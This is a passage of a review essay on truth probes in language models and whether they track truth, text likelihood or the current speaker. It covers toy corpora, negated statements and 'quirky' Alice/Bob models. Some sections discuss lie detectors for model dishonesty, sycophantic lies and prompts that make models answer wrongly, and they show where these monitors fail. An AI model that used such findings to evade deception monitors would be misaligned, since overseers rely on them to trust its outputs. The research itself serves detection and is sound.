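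The three views describe the same circuit differently. On the identity view, the stored attribute is what the authors who agree with each other would say, and the match signal shows whether one of them is writing. On the separate-variable view, the stored attribute is a latent variable. The model uses the same value to predict truthful authors and to recognise untruthful ones, and keeps that value even when the text contradicts it. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this and still deny that the model has beliefs, since storing a frequent falsehood would have lowered the loss just as well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these descriptions because, by design, the true answer is also the most frequent one.

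In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much agreement between unreliable writers can improve a model's accuracy. They simulated experts writing about fictional people and places, and trained GPT-2 on the resulting paragraphs. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts and made mistakes independently. With 100 experts, the model was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

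Both numbers follow from matching the text. If 20% of the authors give the correct answer and the others disagree with each other, the correct answer has a probability of only about 0.20, but every other answer is much less likely. Text likelihood is a poor measure of credence in this case. Someone who knew that 20 of 100 independent witnesses had named the same person, and that no one else had been named more than a couple of times, would be nearly certain who it was. The model's output contains the same kind of evidence for the correct answer.

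Choosing the most frequent answer stops working when people share a misconception, unless those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose 10 of 100 authors know a fact and the other 90 all make the same mistake. If the 90 mention the subject a tenth as often as the 10 do, the text contains 10 correct statements for every 9 mistaken ones, and the most frequent answer is correct. If they mention it a fifth as often, there are 18 mistaken statements for every 10 correct ones. Abreu and colleagues varied how strictly their experts kept to subjects they knew. With enough experts who mostly did so, the model could be highly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A frequency-matching model therefore benefits from expertise without identifying the experts, because their writing habits make correct statements more frequent in the text.

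### True and false answers at equal frequency

A more demanding test makes correct and incorrect answers equally frequent. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a solution containing a mistake. In the main version the mistakes are random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15.

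It is tempting to test such a model by comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution and seeing which it finds more probable. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased. The problems in the corpus could go wrong in about 12 ways on average. A model that had learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which mistake goes with which problem, would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each mistake about 0.04. The correct solution would win every comparison, although the model had only matched the frequencies. The remedy is to add up all the mistakes that could have occurred:

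share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduces the training frequencies now scores exactly 0.500, however many kinds of mistake there are. In the example, the calculation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.5/12).

The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. It scored 77.6% when Krestnikov counted only the mistake that was in the corpus, and it ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of one-to-one comparisons. Most of the apparent preference for truth therefore came from how it was measured. The three smaller models scored between 18.6% and 44.1%, probably because they were bad at the task rather than because they preferred falsehood. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct arithmetic still assigned 36% of the probability to mistakes it had never seen.

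The preference for correct solutions persisted when random mistakes outnumbered them in the training text. With two mistakes for every correct solution, frequency matching would give 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model scored 44.9%. With four, frequency matching would give 20%, and the model scored 36.1%. In both cases, the correct solution had less than half the total probability but considerably more than its share of the text.

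A perfect predictor would score 50% in the main experiment, so these extra points are an error in prediction. A natural explanation is that a network can compute correct answers with a rule that applies to thousands of problems, but has to memorise each random mistake separately. Krestnikov originally argued for a stronger version, in which the preference grows with the length of the shortest description of the false answers, but later withdrew it. In one test, replacing a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the model's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. Making a false rule depend on a longer table of constants did not raise the share either. The cause of the preference has not been established.

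### Mistakes that follow a rule

The preference disappears when the mistakes are consistent. In another version of the corpus, Krestnikov generated all the mistakes in each type of problem from one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The models scored 43.5% to 48.8%, mostly falling short of 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. On problems where the solutions were equally long, they scored 46.7% to 49.3%. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored within a percentage point of 50%, while models of the same sizes trained on random mistakes scored about 55% to 57%.

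The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can predict the mistake. In a further experiment, Krestnikov used a single digit visible in the problem to choose among ten possible mistakes. The larger models could partly learn this pattern, and their share for the correct answer fell to between 43% and 45%. This does not mean they preferred the false system, because the correct answer was still more probable than the particular mistake in the corpus, and the low share could also mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic.

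In one unexplained exception, a perfectly regular false rule was still at a disadvantage to the truth. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct, and the correct answer's share was 55.6% in a model with 86 million parameters.

When a consistent false rule appears more often than the true one in the training text, models tend to prefer it. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it accounted for 60% of the text, and in 90% when it accounted for 80%. To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov copied Wikipedia paragraphs and changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

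These results fit the identity view well. When a false system is consistent and the model sees as much text based on it as on the true one, the training data gives the model no reason to favor either. But the share measures only what the model outputs. A model could score 50% because it computes both answers but cannot determine which system the text follows, and researchers would have to examine its activations to find out.

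### Groups of truthful authors

An earlier experiment did look inside such a model. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models distinguish truth from falsehood by recognising groups of authors. Authors who are right about vaccines tend to be right about the climate too, and they may also share a formal style. A model that groups these authors can predict what one of them will say on a subject it has not seen that author write about. Joshi and colleagues use "persona" to mean what such a group has in common.

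Joshi and colleagues tested this with artificial arithmetic texts. Each text named an author and gave an equation with an invented operator that had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction. For each operator, they picked one meaning at random and called it true. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In a comparison corpus, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

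The researchers trained small transformers on these texts, then trained probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model was about to give the true answer. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the corpus contained a truthful group. With a truthful group, the model also predicted that an author who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about a fourth, which it had not yet seen that author use. Without one, it predicted that the author would use the false reading, apparently because the most similar author in the training text did so.

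The most informative result is that the model seems to compute both the true and the false answer and then select one to suit the author, rather than first identifying the type of author and computing only that author's answer. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false one. For the four authors tested, the first probe was right between 92% and 100% of the time and the second between 79% and 96%, whether or not the author was truthful. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right at most 48% of the time.

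This is close to what the separate-variable view predicts, since the answers exist independently of the author who will use them. But nothing in the corpus marks either answer as the true one. Joshi and colleagues labelled the readings at random, so swapping the words "true" and "false" would turn the truthful group into the untruthful one without changing the corpus's statistics. A probe for truth in this world can only detect membership of a group. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about real models, warning that one cannot conclude that a model has robustly learned what truth is without knowing which features define the group.

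Joshi and colleagues also tested a real model, Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned assistant. Training it on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA raised its rate of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training it on untruthful answers lowered the rate to 10%. No facts carry over between the questions, so the training must have changed something more general. It could have been a tendency to speak as a truthful author, but they note that the benchmark also has superficial patterns, such as the many questions whose correct answer is "no".

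In the arithmetic toy world, the model is given the author's identity but has no independent way to determine which authors are right. In the other toy world, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the authors' names, so their model has to infer the kind of author from the content. It can do this because random errors conflict with the attributes it has memorised.

### Learning more from sources that proved reliable

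A model might also use a source's record during training, and learn more from documents that resemble reliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and gave the model definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that acts as the source and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra. In the first stage, the training text also contained questions and answers about each alias, which agreed with every definition that carried one tag and contradicted every definition that carried another.

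The second stage contained only new definitions and no questions. Some definitions carried the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a tag the model had not seen before. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better about those defined with the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned which one to trust from the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, and a weaker version appeared in a small model trained from scratch on a numerical version of the task.

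They also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether each definition agreed with the answers in the training text. When the tags were 95% reliable, they affected the model's responses more than that agreement did. When asked who an alias stood for, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition with the trusted tag than a true one with the distrusted tag, even though the training text included answers that contradicted the false one.

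Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not find a complete explanation. One possibility is that the first stage changes the network so that learning a definition with the trusted tag also shifts its answers to related questions, and their measurements of the training updates support this. In the standard experiment, a probe could not identify from the activations which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably was not retrieving a fact's source when it answered. If so, a source's reliability could influence what a model stores without the model keeping a record of the source. No simple account of trust explains why, on direct questions about who an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag.

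The word "reliable" can also mislead, because the model responds to whether a document helps it predict other text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect where the documents did not differ in truth. Mixing facts that rarely recur into the training text greatly reduced how many useful facts, meaning those that come up often, a model could store. Putting a special token in front of the useful documents shrank that reduction from 20-fold to 2-fold, and the model learned what the token signified without being told. A popular myth would also count as useful under this definition.

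Later tests with more realistic documents gave mixed results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents asserting invented facts and found that it made little difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the documents' effect. Apparent credibility matters more when the documents are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) prompted models with contradictory synthetic documents and found that they clearly preferred sources with better reputations. Models can evidently estimate a source's credibility, but there is so far little sign that this estimate strongly affects what they learn from realistic training text.

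### When it pays to track truth

A predictor gains from checking whether a statement is true only if the result helps it predict something else. If Ravfogel and colleagues had drawn a separate hidden bit for each attribute, the text would have contained just as many falsehoods, but a mistake about France would not have been evidence of a mistake about Churchill. Checking would then not have improved prediction for any value of ρ, though memorising the correct attributes would still have helped. A model can therefore store facts without any signal that marks statements as true or false, so the absence of a truth direction would not show that it lacks an estimate of how things are.

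Whether the signal follows truth depends on what else separates true statements from false ones. In the arithmetic data of Joshi and colleagues, the only other difference is who wrote them. When mistakes are random, they are spread over many wrong answers, while each question has only one correct answer, so a model that favours agreement will favour the truth. This advantage disappears when the wrong answers agree with each other, as in Krestnikov's consistent corpora.

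Falsehoods in real text also have to fit with what people write about other things. Even if half of all writers believed that the Earth is flat, the text would still contain flight times, time zones and descriptions of eclipses from people who were not thinking about its shape. A single estimate of the Earth's shape that helped to predict all of these would favour the truth for a reason other than how many people assert it. Krestnikov tried a similar idea by adding checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of calculation. Models then ranked the correct solution higher in 71% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters and 61% at 86 million, against 47% and 51% without the checks. However, these one-to-one comparisons have the bias that the share was meant to remove, and Krestnikov did not measure the share for this version.

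The aliases in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work are the other case where the model has evidence beyond the assertions themselves, since the questions and answers show which definitions are right. The model followed that evidence when the tags were uninformative, but when the tags were right 95% of the time it gave more weight to the source, even for definitions that the evidence contradicted.

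## Probes tested where truth and likelihood diverge

Researchers who write their own training text can decide how common each falsehood is. With a model trained on ordinary text, they have to find statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely, and test whether a truth probe tracks truth or likelihood. The conclusions from these decorrelation experiments depend on how the researchers measured likelihood. Some used the probability of a whole statement or a single token, while others relied on the wording of the statements and calculated no probabilities.

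### Adding "not"

The simplest way to separate truth from likelihood is to use negated statements. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false even though most of its words often appear together, while "The city of Beijing is not in Peru" is true but hardly anyone has a reason to write it.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark negated two sets of simple statements, one about which country a city is in and the other about what a Spanish word means. They measured likelihood as the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a base model, gave to the whole statement. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for the original city statements and 0.95 for the original translations. For the negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. They were negative because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

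These correlations allow a rough estimate of how a probe that detected only likelihood would perform. Suppose that half the statements are true, and that the log probabilities of the true and the false ones form two bell curves of equal width. A classifier that labels the more probable half "true" is then right with probability

Φ(r / √(1 − r²))

where r is the correlation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For the negated translations, this is Φ(−1.95), or about 3%.

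| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability | Estimated accuracy of a likelihood classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Translations | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 3% |

A classifier that judged truth by text likelihood would be right about nearly every translation and wrong about nearly every negated one. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes often stayed accurate on the negated statements, so they must have been detecting something other than text likelihood. They could still have been detecting common belief, since nearly everyone who knows of Beijing knows which country it is in. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated translations.

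Probes trained on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", also classified more than 95% of the translations correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The probes transferred well between unrelated subjects, but this is weak evidence that they detect truth rather than likelihood, because a likelihood classifier would do just as well on the translations.

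The early layers of a model may represent something closer to likelihood than to truth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that points from false to true for plain statements about cities points from true to false for negated ones. In later layers the truth directions for the two kinds of statement become perpendicular, and then they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Close association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Larger models also seem to have more general truth directions. The directions from false to true for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

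### A probe trained on likely text

Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to detect likelihood, as a control. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. The passages were nonfactual, such as a programmer's request for help, so the probe could not learn truth from them. The probe was accurate on the translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. On other sets, especially those where the two are negatively correlated, it did worse than chance.

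The control supports the conclusion that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. However, its probe learned whether one token was surprising, while the correlations concern the probability of an entire statement. A probe trained to predict the log probability of whole statements would have matched the correlations more closely.

The intervention results are less clear. Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along each probe's direction and scored the effect, with 1 meaning that the model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels switched completely. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor classifier of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction from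 statements about cities scored 0.81 and 0.95, and the direction from likely text scored 0.68 and 0.27.

Marks and Tegmark were surprised that the likelihood direction worked so well. They suggest this may be because they ran the interventions on the plain translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95. Negated translations would make a better test, because if a direction only makes the pairing of two words look more plausible, a model that handles "not" correctly should become less likely to answer "TRUE".

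### Why some probes failed on negation

Other early probes failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on the activations of LLaMA-30b, another base model from 2023, using plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding the plain scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

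The experiment did not measure likelihood, so it shows that the probes were not detecting truth but does not identify what they detected instead. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label. If it classified 81% to 83% of the plain statements correctly, it would classify only 17% to 19% of the negated ones correctly. The probes' actual accuracy on negated statements was well above that but below chance, so they may have been detecting a mixture of properties.

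Contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no labels, did no better. Its accuracy on pairs of a statement and its negation was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned only which statement contained the negation. It gave the plain statements an average score of 0.97 or more and the negated ones less than 0.04, so the two scores added up to about 1, as the method requires.

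Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the inconsistency comes from weaker models rather than from the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. For the more capable models, the four kinds of probe they tried gave similar results.

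The researchers also checked that the probes were not creating the separation themselves. On plain statements about animals, probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's parameters with random numbers, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

The trend across models is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also did not measure likelihood.

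The layer where a probe is placed also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tests probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

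The change reflects the relative strength of two directions, one that reverses when a statement is negated and one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and after that the stable direction is stronger. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter Llama models at layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the two are equally strong, so some of the failures they attribute to weak models might have disappeared if they had probed a few layers later. This explanation is less convincing for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

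### Transfer from arithmetic to cities

The best evidence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* against the likelihood explanation is a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The false sums were off by 1 to 10. At layer 25, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of statements about cities: plain statements, negated ones, and pairs joined by "and". AUROC can't exceed 1, so the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated statements. A probe that tracked likelihood should have got most of those backwards, judging by the correlation Marks and Tegmark measured for similar statements in a different model.

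The same experiments show how limited a truth direction can be. A harder set contained claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such claims had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. Both tasks use the same facts, but the model can judge a two-city list by comparing two facts, without counting. Similarly, probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three.

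These failures could mean that a model represents the truth of a recalled fact differently from the correctness of a calculation, or that it has not finished working out the answer by the token where the probe is applied. The harder statements are longer, which could also affect the probes. In any case, a probe that works on negated facts may not work on claims that the model has to evaluate in several steps.

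### Popular misconceptions

Another test uses falsehoods that people often repeat. An early comparison of about 1,500 probes did this on Llama-2-13b-chat, a post-trained model. It combined eight ways of computing a probe, 18 datasets and 10 layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions from one dataset and tested on questions from the others, so a probe trained to recognise correct labels for news articles might be tested on comparisons between numbers.

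The measure of success was "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset as a share of the best accuracy achieved by a probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%, and the best probe overall recovered 92.8%. The 80% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because if the best probe for a dataset is 90% accurate, recovering 80% means being right 72% of the time, and guessing between two answers recovers 56%.

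To check that the probes were not just detecting likely statements, the researcher tested them on TruthfulQA, whose false answers are supposed to sound likely because many are common misconceptions. A probe that followed likelihood should therefore tend to prefer the false answers. By this test, 94.6% of the probes with a recovered accuracy above 80% measured more than likelihood.

The 94.6% figure therefore relies on TruthfulQA's design to establish which answers are likely. "Something more than likelihood" is also a weak standard, since a probe could meet it by detecting a mixture of likelihood and truth. Many of the probes did worse than prompting the model to judge how plausible each answer was. Some of TruthfulQA's questions have answers that change over time, such as which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and Joshi and colleagues had already noted superficial patterns in the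 dataset. Its correct answers also tend to be what well-informed people say, so it cannot be used to separate truth from expert opinion.

### Unfamiliar wording

Likelihood could also affect how well a model distinguishes true from false statements, even if the probes are not detecting likelihood. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this by making statements less familiar, for example through typos, negation, word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*, or translation into French and Spanish.

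The measure of likelihood here is perplexity, averaged over all the statements in a set. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so less likely text has higher perplexity. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, the perplexity is 1 / √(0.44 × 0.77), or 1.7. If a typing error lowers the second probability to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 15. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, researchers confirmed that low-perplexity statements contained word sequences common in that data.

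On a set of simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the wording was changed. Across all four sets in the study, some of them much harder, a small neural-network probe started between 0.75 and 0.98. Scores fell in all four model families as the changes raised perplexity. The researchers retrained the probes on the altered statements, unlike in the tests of transfer, so the decline cannot be due to a direction learned from one kind of wording failing on another. Scores fell even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. The scores of P(True), which uses the model's own answer about whether a statement is correct, fell faster than those of the probes.

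This relationship between truth and likelihood differs from the one Marks and Tegmark tested. The perplexity is averaged over true and false statements together, so it does not indicate which of the two is more likely. The results suggest that models separate truth from falsehood best when the wording is familiar, not that truth probes are really likelihood probes. An estimate of truth that did not depend on wording would ideally survive a change in word order. But some of the loss could arise before the model evaluates the claim, because typing errors and machine translation can make a statement hard to understand.

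### Contexts that make false answers likely

Post-training for honesty makes true answers more likely, so a probe trained on a post-trained model's honest and dishonest answers could learn likelihood instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with a prompt that made the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. The prompt described a scoring rule that rewards false answers and gave examples of questions answered incorrectly. Likelihood here is the probability of an answer in its context, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured the probability of a statement on its own.

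On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities and translations separated true from false answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00. Six probes that other researchers had designed to detect dishonesty or deception scored between 0.40 and 0.79. Some were trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and others on role-play or on the model's answer to a single question about itself. Another lie detector, which uses the model's activations when it answers "Did you lie?", scored 1.00.

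The statement probes probably did well because their training data contained both plain and negated statements, so likelihood could not predict the labels. But passing this test does not show that a probe detects truth. In another of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer to "What is 7+6?" appeared as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and an incorrect answer as "[11]", which follows it. The same probes scored only 0.07 and 0.11, ranking wrong answers that followed the instruction above right answers that broke it.

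Von Klinski and colleagues then added training questions whose prompts demanded the wrong answer. The wrong answer had more than 99% of the total probability of the two possible answers. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on both tests. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from likelihood and from obedience. They expect that other properties could still mislead the probe.

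### General and specific truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe can fail to transfer even if the model has a general representation of truth. They propose that models contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain will usually find a mixture of these, so it may fail elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise finds that a truth probe can fail even when another linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations.

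Ying and colleagues tested probes mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but not on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to an exam question because the user said they believed a different one. The probes also failed when the user had asked for falsehoods, so that a true statement counted as the lie. The typical AUROC on these two datasets was about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each.

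The researchers did not measure likelihood, but the sycophancy test limits its influence. The model itself produced both the sycophantic answers and those that kept its original choice, so it was inclined to give both kinds in that context. Likelihood alone would therefore be a poor way to tell them apart.

Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the post-trained version. Du and colleagues found that truth directions for simple statements changed little after post-training, so the drop may come mainly from a change in how the model handles a user's opinion.

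Ying and colleagues looked for different kinds of directions by training a probe on all the domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. They repeated this to obtain five perpendicular directions, each of which worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a dataset about insider trading. After further removals, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in all the others.

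The success of a combined probe does not show that the model itself uses a general estimate of truth. Suppose a model marked the truth of claims about cities along one axis and the truth of claims about fiction along another, with each axis inactive when the text was about the other subject. A probe that added the two values would work for both subjects, even though nothing in the model added them. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a general direction could be such a combination.

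Their interventions are consistent with this. They shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

for 1,024 factual questions. Shifting along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by about 5%. Shifting along the general directions lowered it by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which resembles the training data of most of the specific directions. Even so, a direction can be useful for monitoring a model without meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use it.

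### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Most truth probes label every statement true or false, even if it concerns something absent from the model's training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third class, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge doesn't clearly support or contradict. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created such statements by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and included negated versions of all three classes. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

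The probe consists of three classifiers, each of which separates one kind of statement (true, false, or "neither") from everything else. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe also examines every token instead of only the last one, because the sentence makes no claim until the name of the country appears. Probes trained only on last tokens sometimes gave confident labels to words such as "the" and "of" at the start of a sentence.

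For comparison, the researchers let ordinary two-class probes withhold judgment when a statement did not clearly fit either class. These probes still often labelled statements about invented places and drugs true or false with high confidence. The three-class probe was more accurate and transferred better between subjects. A high score on an ordinary probe may therefore not be a credence, since it could be high only because the probe has no third class.

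It is less certain that the third class represents a lack of support. The researchers did not compare the text likelihoods of the three classes, and invented names are by design absent from ordinary text. A classifier that detected unfamiliar names could therefore identify most of the "neither" statements, and it would transfer from cities to medicines because all three datasets use invented names. Statements about real but obscure cities would be a better test. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its invented examples need further validation and suggests using statements about events after a model's training data ends.

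The true and false classes are harder to explain this way, because their statements use real names and half of the statements are negated. In the three-class probe, the directions for these two classes had an average "effective rank" of 1.93. Exact opposites would lie along a single line and have an effective rank of 1, while two perpendicular directions of equal length would have 2. Evidence for a claim and evidence against it may therefore be partly separate in a model's activations, and a single number between false and true cannot capture that separation.

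The researchers also tested whether the "true" direction affects predictions, using text likelihood as the outcome. After text such as "The city of Riga is in", they shifted the activation forwards or backwards along the direction and recorded how this changed the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. For example, if shifting forwards instead of backwards raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and that of the random ending by 0.2, the effect specific to the correct ending is 0.4.

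They divided this effect by the variation their statistical model left unexplained, which gave an average of 0.44 for the three-class probe and 0.16 for a mass-mean probe. These figures don't show whether the effect was positive or negative, so a direction that made the correct ending less likely would also score well. But they indicate that the directions affect correct endings differently from random ones, as expected if the model uses the same information to judge finished statements and to predict the endings of unfinished ones.

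## Experiments that change the speaker, the context or the training documents

Researchers can also keep a statement the same and change the speaker, the preceding text or the model's training documents, all of which affect the model's prediction. These experiments test the identity view most directly. Suppose the speaker usually answers questions incorrectly. A probe that reads what the current speaker would say should change its output to match, while on the separate-variable view, a probe that reads the model's estimate of the facts should not. The identity view is also compatible with an unchanged output, but only if the model still computes what a reliable source would say while predicting an unreliable one.

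### A speaker who makes systematic mistakes

In an early experiment of this kind, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). They fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 fine-tuned models. Bob's mistakes follow a different rule in each set. For example, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, puts a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, and accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

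The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's contexts, where the correct answer and the model's answer coincide. A probe could therefore learn either. They then applied the probes to Bob's contexts, where the two differ, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, so the probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

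In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly still matched the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but in later layers they sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give instead. The late layers still contained the correct answer, since a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own contexts scored 0.862 on the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

These probes were clearly not tracking what the current speaker would say, which is the result the separate-variable view predicts. A defender of the identity view can say that the probes track what Alice would say, since she is always right, but has to explain why the model computes her answer when Bob is the one answering. Bob's rules for capitals and hemispheres don't depend on the correct answer, so computing it doesn't help predict his. The computation might just be left over from pretraining, since the main experiments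 used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes a model relatively little. But when Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters, the best probes still recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for LoRA on the same models.

The result is some evidence that the model uses one computation for several speakers, but this may not be unique to truth. Probes trained on Bob's answers in his contexts also failed to follow the model's output when the researchers moved them to Alice's contexts. This makes sense if the model works out which city is the largest whoever is speaking, since Bob's rule also picks out a fact about the world. The probe finds the correct answer rather than Bob's because it was trained on labels that mark the correct answer.

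### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences

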